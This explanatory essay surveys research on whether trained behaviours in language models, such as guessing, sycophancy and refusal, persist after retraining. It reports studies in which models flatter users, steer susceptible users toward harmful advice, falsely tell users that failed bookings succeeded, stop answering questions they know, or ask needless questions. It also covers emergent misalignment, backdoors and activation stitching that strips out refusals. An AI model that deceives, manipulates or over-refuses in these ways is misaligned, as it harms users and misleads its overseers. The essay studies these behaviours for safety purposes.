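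The researchers got the model to start abstaining by first fine-tuning it on data in which 30 per cent of the target answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an even less generous reward for abstaining, −0.5, it abstained on 39 per cent of the mathematics problems. Some of this abstention may be imitation left over from the fine-tuning. Correct answers also fell to 35 per cent, compared with 66 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. The test sets held only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

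Models don't always resist a new reward, and some change far too much. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports experiments on models that search for information before they answer. When reinforcement learning started without a preparatory fine-tuning stage, a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time. The model could already refuse, and doing so earned a small but certain reward. With a preparatory stage, models trained on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions stayed overconfident and kept answering both. How much a new reward changes a model can therefore depend on what the model was likely to do beforehand.

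### Does a longer history take longer to undo?

In all of these mechanisms, the length of the old training matters only through the policy it left behind. It matters directly for a learner that keeps a record of its experience, such as the agent Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse in *Alignment by Socialization*. This agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. They imagine many copies of the agent, of which only those that chose the rewarded action reproduce. The population grows fastest in the long run if it splits between the two actions in proportion to how often each is rewarded, so the agent estimates these proportions by counting.

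Suppose that humans reward the rule of conduct $n_H$ times in some situation, and that the agent then enters an automated training environment that rewards only the task. The researchers call the first phase socialization. After $n$ contrary experiences, the probability that the agent breaks the rule is

$$f=\frac{\alpha+n}{\alpha+\beta_0+n_H+n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_0$ describe its initial leaning and are both 1 if it has none. The probability reaches one half when $n$ equals $n_H$, so undoing a lesson takes as many experiences as teaching it did. Some copies will break the rule much sooner. The last column of the table assumes that an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy each time.

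| Earlier experiences rewarding conduct | Contrary experiences until half of copies break the rule | Until a violation has more likely than not been seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, with finite memory | At most 7 | At most 5 |

The agent in the last row gradually forgets old experiences because each new one moves its probability a tenth of the way towards the action just rewarded. Seven contrary experiences are therefore enough to reverse any amount of earlier training.

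Brennan and colleagues mostly worry about good conduct wearing away, but the same arithmetic applies to a bad strategy. An agent that has been rewarded 100 times for breaking the rule breaks it 99 per cent of the time. It takes 100 opposite experiences to reduce this to 50 per cent and about 900 to reduce it to 10 per cent.

In both the counting model and the gradient model, a policy that is 99 per cent committed after one-sided training takes about ten times as long to reverse as one that is 90 per cent committed. The models differ when a policy has learned from mixed rewards. A counting agent with 500 experiences on each side chooses each action half the time, and ten more experiences hardly change that. A policy trained by gradients changes fastest when its probability is one half, however long it took to get there. Retraining an evenly split model with a long training history would therefore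 show which account fits better.

### What does memory do in a neural network?

The researchers also trained small neural networks on 144 situations that differed in how much the task and the rule mattered. Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded. Others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a network more likely to repeat the actions that earned it rewards. Networks of each kind trained either on only their latest experience or with full replay, in which every update draws on the network's whole history.

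The networks had about 139 experiences of human reward per situation, then up to 21 in which only the task gave reward. The table covers the situations in which humans never reward breaking the rule.

| Learner | How often it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Counting agent | 13% after 21 contrary experiences |
| Prediction network, full replay | 12% after 21 |
| Prediction network, no replay | Over 97% after 3.5 |
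| REINFORCE network, full replay | Never, even after 21 |
| REINFORCE network, no replay | Always after 10 |

Replay kept the policy in place in both kinds of network. It also preserved bad behaviour when the order was reversed and the task-only training came first. The prediction network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after about 14 experiences of task-only reward per situation, followed by 139 of human reward. Without replay, the rate fell below 10 per cent within about 30 experiences in total across all the situations.

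Because the REINFORCE network without replay had been following the rule with near certainty, the gradient derivation implies that it should have changed more slowly than it did. It probably changed faster because all 144 situations shared one set of weights. The network was already choosing the task in some situations, and rewards there could have reinforced the same choice in the rest, much as the switch to the hammer spread between obstacles. Stickiness calculated for one prompt in isolation may therefore overstate how hard a behaviour is to change in a network that generalizes.

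Language models don't store a tally of their experiences, and Brennan and colleagues have proposed but not yet run an experiment to test whether replay would affect them the same way. If it does, the choice of retraining data matters as much as the new reward. A developer who mixes in old high-scoring replies to stop the model from forgetting its other skills would also keep reinforcing the old guesses, unless the corrected grader rescored those replies.

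## Can feedback from deployment remove the behaviour?

If the hospital complains that the model guesses at doses, the developer could retrain it. One option is to train it on questions with known answers, using a score that penalises wrong doses according to the harm they were found to cause in deployment. Another is to collect doctors' ratings of the model's replies and train the model to earn higher ones. Ratings are easier to collect because doctors give them as they use the model, but they correct the behaviour only if doctors give the highest ratings to the replies that serve them best.

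### What happens when errors cost points?

Stating a penalty in the prompt hardly changed how often models guessed, so Mohamadi and colleagues also put the penalty into the reward. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. They trained several copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The value of $\lambda$ was almost the only difference between the copies.

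With no penalty, the model got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of one reduced errors to below 2 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from about 84 to 77.5 per cent. With this penalty, the model abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones, so it had learned roughly which puzzles it was likely to get wrong. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

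The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The last two columns of the table show their results with two possible deployment costs applied.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 10 |
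|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty nearly halved the errors and lost only one correct answer in a hundred. The large penalty left a third of the questions unanswered, which is worthwhile only where an error is much worse than no answer. The same trade-off appeared on medical exam questions and on a second set of medical questions that the models had not trained on.

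Retraining can therefore remove much of the guessing, but it produces another fixed policy, suited to another fixed penalty for wrong answers. If the hospital's model later moved to a homework service, it would decline questions that a student would want it to attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model on MATH with penalties from 0 to 10 stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. Training produced little adjustment to the stated penalty even though the rewards favoured it, as they did in the earlier calculation with two penalties.

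A system can also pass unanswered questions to someone else. When the researchers passed them down a chain of increasingly less cautious models, ending with the one trained on a penalty of one, the chain got 88.5 per cent of the MATH problems right and 6.9 per cent wrong, almost the same as the last model alone. Adding the model trained without a penalty brought errors back up to 10 per cent. A hospital would therefore do better to pass unanswered questions to a pharmacist than to another model.

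### How can training silence a model that knows the answer?

The model that always abstained was too cautious even for a penalty of 20, at which a model should answer only when it is more than 95 per cent sure. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99 per cent of the puzzles it chose to answer. Scored with a penalty of 20, that copy averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains gets zero, so training had missed a better policy.

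Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ the log-odds under the reference policy, and $m=q-\lambda(1-q)$ the average score for answering when the chance of being right is $q$. Leaving out the learning rate, training with a KL penalty changes $v$ at the rate

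$$\frac{dv}{dt}=p(1-p)\left[\,m-\frac{1}{\beta}(v-v_0)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. The factor $p(1-p)$, which makes a nearly certain policy slow to change, multiplies both terms, so both have hardly any effect on a model that has almost stopped answering.

This does no harm if every question has its own adjustable $v$. Each one settles at $v_0+\beta m$, and with enough optimization pressure the model answers exactly those questions where answering raises the expected reward. In a real network, however, questions share weights. Suppose the model would get half of its questions right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, and that a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses 4.5. Answering then earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, for an overall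 average loss of about 1.5. The quickest way to raise the reward is to answer all questions less often, so the model stops answering the easy ones too. By the time it answers one question in a thousand, both forces are about a hundred times weaker than when it answered 88 per cent.

The KL penalty is also too small to prevent this. If the reference policy answers each question with a probability of 88 per cent, a policy that never answers has a divergence from it of only $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.1$. With a coefficient of 0.05, at the high end of the usual range, the penalty is about 0.1 points, while never answering raises the reward by 1.3. The change looks like progress to the developer because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero.

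Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, tracking 500 that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also largely stopped answering within ten steps, but began again after more than 6,000. A similar recovery may have happened faster in one of the logic-puzzle runs, where, with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97 per cent around step 80 and was back to 10 per cent by step 300.

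GRPO, the training method that compares several replies to the same question, can also distort the penalty. The standard version takes the difference between each reply's reward and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a score of $-\sqrt{7}\approx-2.6$ whether it lost one point or nine. When answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a one-point penalty, so training encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without this division, so the distortion can't explain their results.

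The proposed repair is to take abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence $c$. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, its reward is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2,\qquad \alpha>1$$

This is the Brier reward with an extra term that maintains the model's incentive to answer correctly. If $\alpha$ is too small, accuracy can fall, as it did when Tan and colleagues tested the doubled Brier reward, which is equivalent to $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

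After deployment, separate software shows the answer only if the confidence exceeds a threshold. In three runs on the small model, the share of questions the system answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, while accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The hospital could then raise its threshold when the stakes rise, without retraining the model. But the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity and have not tested whether the model could state it in words. They also designed the mixture of questions to trigger the collapse, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Other researchers have trained models with a penalty of one and reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal. That result is consistent with the theory if answering every question did not lose points on average in their data.

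### Does the new caution carry over to other conditions?

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B to abstain at confidence thresholds of 60, 75 and 90 per cent, then tested it at 65 and 85. At a threshold $\tau$, a right answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one lost $\tau$ and an abstention earned nothing. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the researchers also tested the model on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

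They compared this with leaving the model unchanged and with filtering its answers. One filter used the original model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted to match how often it was right. The other used a "selector", a separate copy of the model trained to recognise correct answers. The table averages results across the two test thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong when answered | NQ-Open: score |
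|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty follows the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
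| Original model with trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, even at thresholds and on questions it had not trained on, but the model did not learn to adjust its caution to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65 to 85 per cent reduced the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the version trained with a fixed penalty. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than a model that never answers.

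The scoring helps to explain the weak response. If all the sampled replies to a question are answers, raising $\tau$ lowers each of their scores by the same amount. Training compares each reply with the others in its group, so the change cancels out. The threshold therefore affects training only through groups that mix answers with abstentions. The runs were also short, at 504 questions each, and the differences between the reinforcement-learning variants changed direction between runs. The selector's advantage over the filter on TriviaQA was consistent across all three runs. However, the selector only hides some of the guesses from the user, and the model still makes them.

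All these methods need someone to mark the answers. Unlike a benchmark question, a doctor's question usually has no answer key, so developers find user ratings attractive.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Its training had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

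OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply one unit below a frank one, while the ratings score it two units above. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.4 units lower overall. At 60 per cent, it scores 0.2 units higher, and training then makes flattery more common. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

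OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests a model had to pass before deployment measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small group and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the positive metrics over their impressions.

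The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system instructions, which reduced much of the harm within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about a day. Restoring old weights removes whatever the latest training added, but it also brings back every fault the old version had, and it can't remove a behaviour that every earlier version shared.

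### Why do ratings miss the harm?

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. People rate a reply when they read it, but its consequences may come weeks later or never reach the person who rated it.

In the earlier example, the doctor's model had a 30 per cent chance that its dose was right. If doctors notice only one wrong dose in five before they rate the reply, the guess looks right to them $0.3+0.7\times0.8=86$ per cent of the time. Even if the developer deducts three points for every error that a doctor reports, guessing appears to earn $0.86-3\times0.14=0.44$ points, when its real value is −1.8. An honest "I don't know" disappoints the doctor immediately, so retraining on these ratings would strengthen the guessing.

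Few users leave ratings, and those who do are unusual. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) says that people rate a reply because something delighted them or, far more often, because something went wrong. It cites a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34 per cent of its replies were good, when the true figure was 83 per cent. If every reply is either good or bad, users who got a bad reply must have been more than nine times as likely to leave a rating as users who got a good one. A developer can partly correct for who leaves ratings by estimating quality separately within groups of similar conversations and weighting each group by its true size, but this can't reveal an error that none of the raters noticed.

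Flattery is hard to catch through user feedback because users may be pleased with it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that people value truthfulness in principle, but their preferences can still reward agreement. The study therefore measured what users thought of an assistant separately from how their opinions, confidence and writing changed after using it. A developer who collects only ratings would not see those changes.

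### What do models learn from live users?

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meta on its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, to the chatbot's replies, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

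| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models' replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The models also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model therefore favoured goodbyes, even though they had not caused the hearts, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was still talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

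The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people rarely love a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. They did not measure sycophancy, but the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may most welcome flattery.

After its own episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta's data suggest that this may not be enough. People whose early conversations contained more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. This is only a correlation, but flattery could make people return, so a measure of who comes back would not necessarily count against it.

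Feedback from programmers is a harder test than a heart emoji, because programmers find out fairly soon whether code works. The company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.3 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the reward depended partly on the edits the model made, and nothing penalised it for code it did not write. Composer therefore learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, for the same reason that a model can learn to answer "I don't know". The share of replies with edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

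Such a habit can spread beyond the tasks that taught it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, trained with simulated customers who left out necessary information at first, so asking for more was often right. The model then asked unnecessary questions in other conversations too. The developers added two graders to the reward, one for needless content and one for withholding an answer, and these reduced the questions, though the report gives no rates. In both this case and Cursor's, the developers noticed an unwanted trained strategy and removed at least part of it by changing the reward. They could also count the behaviour, which is much easier with questions than with flattery.

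### Can a model learn from what users say next?

A user's next message often contains more information than a rating. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model its own reply together with the user's follow-up, and measure how the follow-up changes the probability the model would have given to each piece of the reply:

$$A_i=\ln\frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

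Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th word or word fragment, given the conversation and the reply up to that point, and $p_i'$ is its probability given the follow-up as well. Training makes a word more likely if its score $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if the user asks for a more formal email, "Hey" gets a negative score. An unrelated follow-up leaves the scores close to zero.

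Training on 14,000 real conversations slightly raised Qwen3-8B's scores on all five benchmark measures, including one of general knowledge. In another test, a simulated user preferred one style of reply for 250 interactions and then preferred the opposite. The smaller Qwen3-4B quickly reversed what it had learned. A trained style therefore need not persist, at least when the training is recent and the feedback clearly favours the opposite style. The training method also evaluates each word separately, which gives the model far more to learn from than one score per reply.

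The researchers did not measure sycophancy or overconfidence before and after training, and there is reason to worry about both. The method scores a reply by how much more or less likely the model would have been to give it had it known what the user would say next. Many models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 80 per cent, but only 40 per cent once it has read "I don't think that's right". The score for the right answer is then $\ln 0.5\approx-0.7$, and training makes that answer less likely in future conversations, even before anyone objects. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' follow-up messages may encourage misleading replies and that their method can't by itself distinguish good feedback from bad.

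Other methods turn follow-ups into a reward, which may directly favour flattery. In *WildReward* (2026), a language model labels each reply by the user's reaction. A reaction such as "Great point!" followed by a further question earns a high label. The instructions let the labeller check the reply's quality when the user's attitude is unclear, but not when the user is clearly delighted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on users' words, though on a fixed collection of past conversations. The paper predicts larger gains from a model that keeps learning as people use it. Such a model's replies would influence the feedback it is later trained on.

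### Could training single out susceptible users?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is enough for most users to give sensible ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users discussed personal problems, and the model could read notes about each user's character. Only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval.

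The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and behaved normally with the rest. In one pair of conversations, a chef called Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him explore the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it told him his staff and family were weak and he should assert his dominance.

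When the input shows which users are susceptible, the highest-scoring policy treats them differently, because nothing in the training rewards treating all users alike. The ratings of the 98 per cent of users who rate sensibly therefore protect only those users.

Standard tests did not detect the change. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same on two sycophancy benchmarks as it had before training, presumably because the benchmark questions contained no signs of a susceptible user. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In one setting, the model booked tickets with a faulty tool and had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded,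 which they couldn't check. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

The models were small and the users were simulated, some with instructions to reward bad advice. The result shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in practice. Simulated users may also differ from people in relevant ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in human conversations, sycophancy from either the user or the model predicted more sycophancy in the other's next reply. When a language model played the user, the chatbot became less sycophantic in response to the user's sycophancy. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated users could therefore miss mutual flattery that builds up with real ones.

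### What stops a developer from retraining?

Even when a good reward is available, someone has to decide to use it. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, examines why the behaviour of today's models may carry over into later ones. It is mainly about model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave, but much of the argument also applies to trained strategies.

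A behaviour can persist without anyone deciding to keep it, because developers train new models partly on text generated by old ones. Blank and colleagues found an example in which training on pairs of answers taught a model to give in to objections, even though hardly anyone objected in those pairs. A developer could correct the reward for the next model and still pass on the guessing through the examples used to prepare that model. Forethought expects developers to overcome this fairly easily for narrow, noticeable behaviours by adding training data that shows the opposite behaviour. Broad attitudes may be harder to change.

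Companies have their own reasons to keep a model's behaviour unchanged. After billions of conversations, they know most of the current model's faults, and a substantial change could introduce new ones. Legal, technical and commercial teams may all have to give their approval again. Customers have built software that depends on how the model behaves, and users grow attached to its manner. Forethought says this attachment is why OpenAI found it hard to drop GPT-4o. Public expectations can also preserve a behaviour, which is welcome when the behaviour is good. For example, if people expect models to be politically impartial, a company that made its model partisan would face an outcry.

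OpenAI's written specification already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company had no test that could stop that month's release. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat faults such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Forethought recommends building the training data and tests for an alternative behaviour before anyone needs it, and trying it out on models that only the company's staff use.

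A developer who retrains a model to flatter less should expect some ratings to fall. If the release still depends on an A/B test of those ratings, the corrected model may lose to its predecessor.

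## Does a removed behaviour come back?

Suppose retraining works, and the doctor's model now answers "I don't know" instead of guessing a dose. The tendency to guess may be gone from the weights, or it may only be suppressed. The replies look the same either way until conditions change. Psychologists have long faced the same uncertainty about extinction, the decline of a response that is no longer rewarded. They study it by looking for conditions in which the response returns.

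### How do extinguished responses return in animals?

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, describes four ways:

- **Spontaneous recovery.** Some time passes after extinction, and the response reappears when the experimenter next tests the animal.
- **Renewal.** The animal learns the response in one setting, stops making it in another, and starts again when it returns to the first.
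- **Reinstatement.** The animal meets the outcome by itself. For example, a rat fears a tone that came with shocks, then loses the fear by hearing the tone alone many times. After a few shocks without the tone, it fears the tone again.
- **Rapid reacquisition.** The old pairing resumes, and the animal often relearns it faster than it did the first time.

Crombag and Shaham's experiment shows how strong renewal can be. Rats learned over ten sessions to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then had 20 extinction sessions, in which the lever delivered nothing. Some rats had extinction in the original chamber and others in a different one, and pressing declined equally fast in both groups. When all the rats were tested in the original chamber, still without the drug, those that had had extinction in the different chamber pressed about as much as they had at the start of extinction.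 Longer extinction doesn't necessarily prevent renewal. In a study of fear, renewal was no weaker after 100 extinction trials than after 20.

These results are hard to explain if extinction erases what the animal learned. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of learning, implies erasure because each unrewarded trial lowers a stored value, much like the one described earlier, until nothing is left. A value that had fallen to zero could not rise again just because the rat changed rooms. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely agree that the model's prediction of erasure is wrong.

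The alternative is that extinction adds a second lesson and leaves the first in memory. Bouton compares the tone to an ambiguous word, whose meaning depends on the setting. The second lesson depends more on its setting than the first does, as if the animal had stored it as an exception for a particular place and time. On this view, spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal in which the passage of time changes the setting. A reminder of extinction, such as a brief cue from the extinction sessions, reduces both renewal and spontaneous recovery.

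The evidence suggests that a removed behaviour often comes back, but not always. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, say that extinction depends "at least partly" on new learning, and *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* cites data suggesting that some erasure may also occur. Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, examined 749 changes of person, setting or task among 98 patients in treatment. The challenging behaviour returned after 25 per cent of the changes by one criterion and 40 per cent by another, most often when the task changed.

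### Does occasional reward make a behaviour last longer?

Animals often keep responding for longer after rewards stop if only some of their responses were rewarded in training. This is called the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes an explanation based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. An animal that gives up after ten missing rewards will stop after ten responses if every response was rewarded in training, but only after 50 if one in five was. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives a related explanation, in which occasional reward makes extinction harder to distinguish from training. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports that the effect did not appear in mice, so it is not universal.

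Flattery and guessing both earn reward only some of the time, because some raters prefer frankness and many guesses are wrong. Animals tend to persist longer in behaviours that were rewarded only some of the time, so by analogy flattery and guessing should be especially persistent in language models. Whether the analogy holds depends on where the learning takes place.

For learning in the weights, the earlier two-response model of guessing and abstaining predicts the opposite. If guessing earns one point every time and abstaining earns nothing, 108 units of training raise guessing from 50 to 99 per cent. If guessing earns the point only half the time, the same training raises it to 98 per cent. With a one-point advantage for abstaining, reversing the first policy takes 108 units, but reversing the second takes only 54, because occasional reward left it less strongly weighted towards guessing.

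The key-and-hammer game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues illustrates how learning from the context could show the animal effect. Suppose that the locks on 5 per cent of the chests have changed and the player has one attempt left. If the key always opened a chest whose lock had not changed, a single failure would prove that the lock had changed. If the key works four times in five, the player should switch to the hammer after two failures, and if it works half the time, after four. A model that reasons well about its context should therefore persist longer with an unreliable method, because each failure is weaker evidence that the method has stopped working.

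### What would count as a return in a language model?

Retraining differs from extinction because developers reward a different response instead of only removing the reward for the old one. If every reply began to earn zero, policy gradient would leave the policy unchanged, because no reply would score better than another. Retraining resembles what psychologists call counterconditioning, in which, for example, a tone that used to predict a shock now predicts food. Bouton reports that spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement all occur after counterconditioning too.

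Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in a model with frozen weights. If a behaviour seems to return, either the context or the model has changed. Reinstatement is also hard to translate, because a training algorithm attaches each reward to a reply rather than delivering it on its own. Reacquisition is easy to test by training the model on the old data again.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the closest counterpart to renewal in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. This kind of training can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and it then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high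 when the system instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding tasks.

That higher rate was still only 0.41 per cent, and it came mainly from two of the eight questions. The cue had a much larger effect in a related experiment, in which the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless chat from the start. With 20 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time normally and 22 per cent of the time with the coding instructions. But no later training had tried to remove the behaviour, so this result shows how mixed data can hide it.

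The Python result is better described as incomplete generalization than as relapse. The later training used ordinary chat, and nothing shows that it ever fully removed the behaviour in the coding format. Renewal in rats has the same structure, because the rats that resumed pressing had never gone unrewarded in the original chamber. In a strict relapse, the correction works on a set of prompts and later fails on those prompts. A researcher has to repeat the original test after further training to detect relapse, and try new prompts before that training to detect incomplete generalization.

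### Can an earlier model's activity bring its behaviour back?

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers for every token (a word or word fragment) to the next. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) used these numbers to test how much of a model's past remains usable. They ran a fine-tuned model and the earlier model it came from on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's numbers with the earlier model's, and the remaining fine-tuned layers continued from there. They repeated this for every token of the reply. This procedure, called activation stitching, in effect combines the earlier model's early layers with the fine-tuned model's later ones.

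Across 13 pairs of models, stitching generally moved the fine-tuned model back towards the earlier model's behaviour. The table covers six pairs in which the fine-tuned model had learned to refuse harmful requests. Depth is the percentage of layers that came from the earlier model.

| Fine-tuned model | Effect on refusals of harmful requests | Depth at which refusals were halfway back | Depth by which sycophancy reverted |
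|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fell almost to zero | 31% | 19–25% |
| Mistral-7B | Fell almost to zero | 31% | 19–25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Fell by about half | 35% | 46–60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fell least, to its predecessor's high rate | 58% | 46–60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fell by about half | 75% | 46–60% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | Fell by about half | 88% | 19–25% |

The replies mostly remained fluent, although Llama-2-7B often produced unusable text when more than about 30 per cent of its layers came from the earlier model. Random noise of the same size as the replacement did not have the same effect on refusals. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, refusals stayed at 98 per cent with noise but fell to 28 per cent with the replacement.

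Sharma and Trivedi report that sycophancy increased, by up to 80 per cent in Tülu 3. However, their main text defines the measured rate as how often the model disagrees with the user, while their appendix defines it as how often the model agrees. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made Tülu 3 side with users' opinions more often, so a return to its behaviour before that training could mean less sycophancy, not more.

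Stitching could also reverse bad training. Some models had become broadly misaligned after learning to give bad medical advice. They gave almost no misaligned answers once about 40 per cent of their layers came from the original model. Backdoors, which are behaviours that training ties to a secret trigger, disappeared only when more than half of the layers came from the original model.

Stitching did not always reverse training. When the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests by updating all its weights (full fine-tuning), stitching did not bring refusals halfway back at any layer in any of five runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, behaviours taught by full fine-tuning either never reverted or reverted only at layer 30 or 31 of 32. The same behaviours reverted at layers 12 to 20 when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

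### Why doesn't stitching show that the behaviour will return?

Stitching bypasses the fine-tuned model's early layers and gives its later layers activations from the model before fine-tuning. It shows that the later layers remain compatible with those activations. In ordinary use, however, the later layers receive only the output of the fine-tuned early layers, which leads to the new behaviour. Renewal in a rat, the return of an extinguished behaviour, requires only a change of room.

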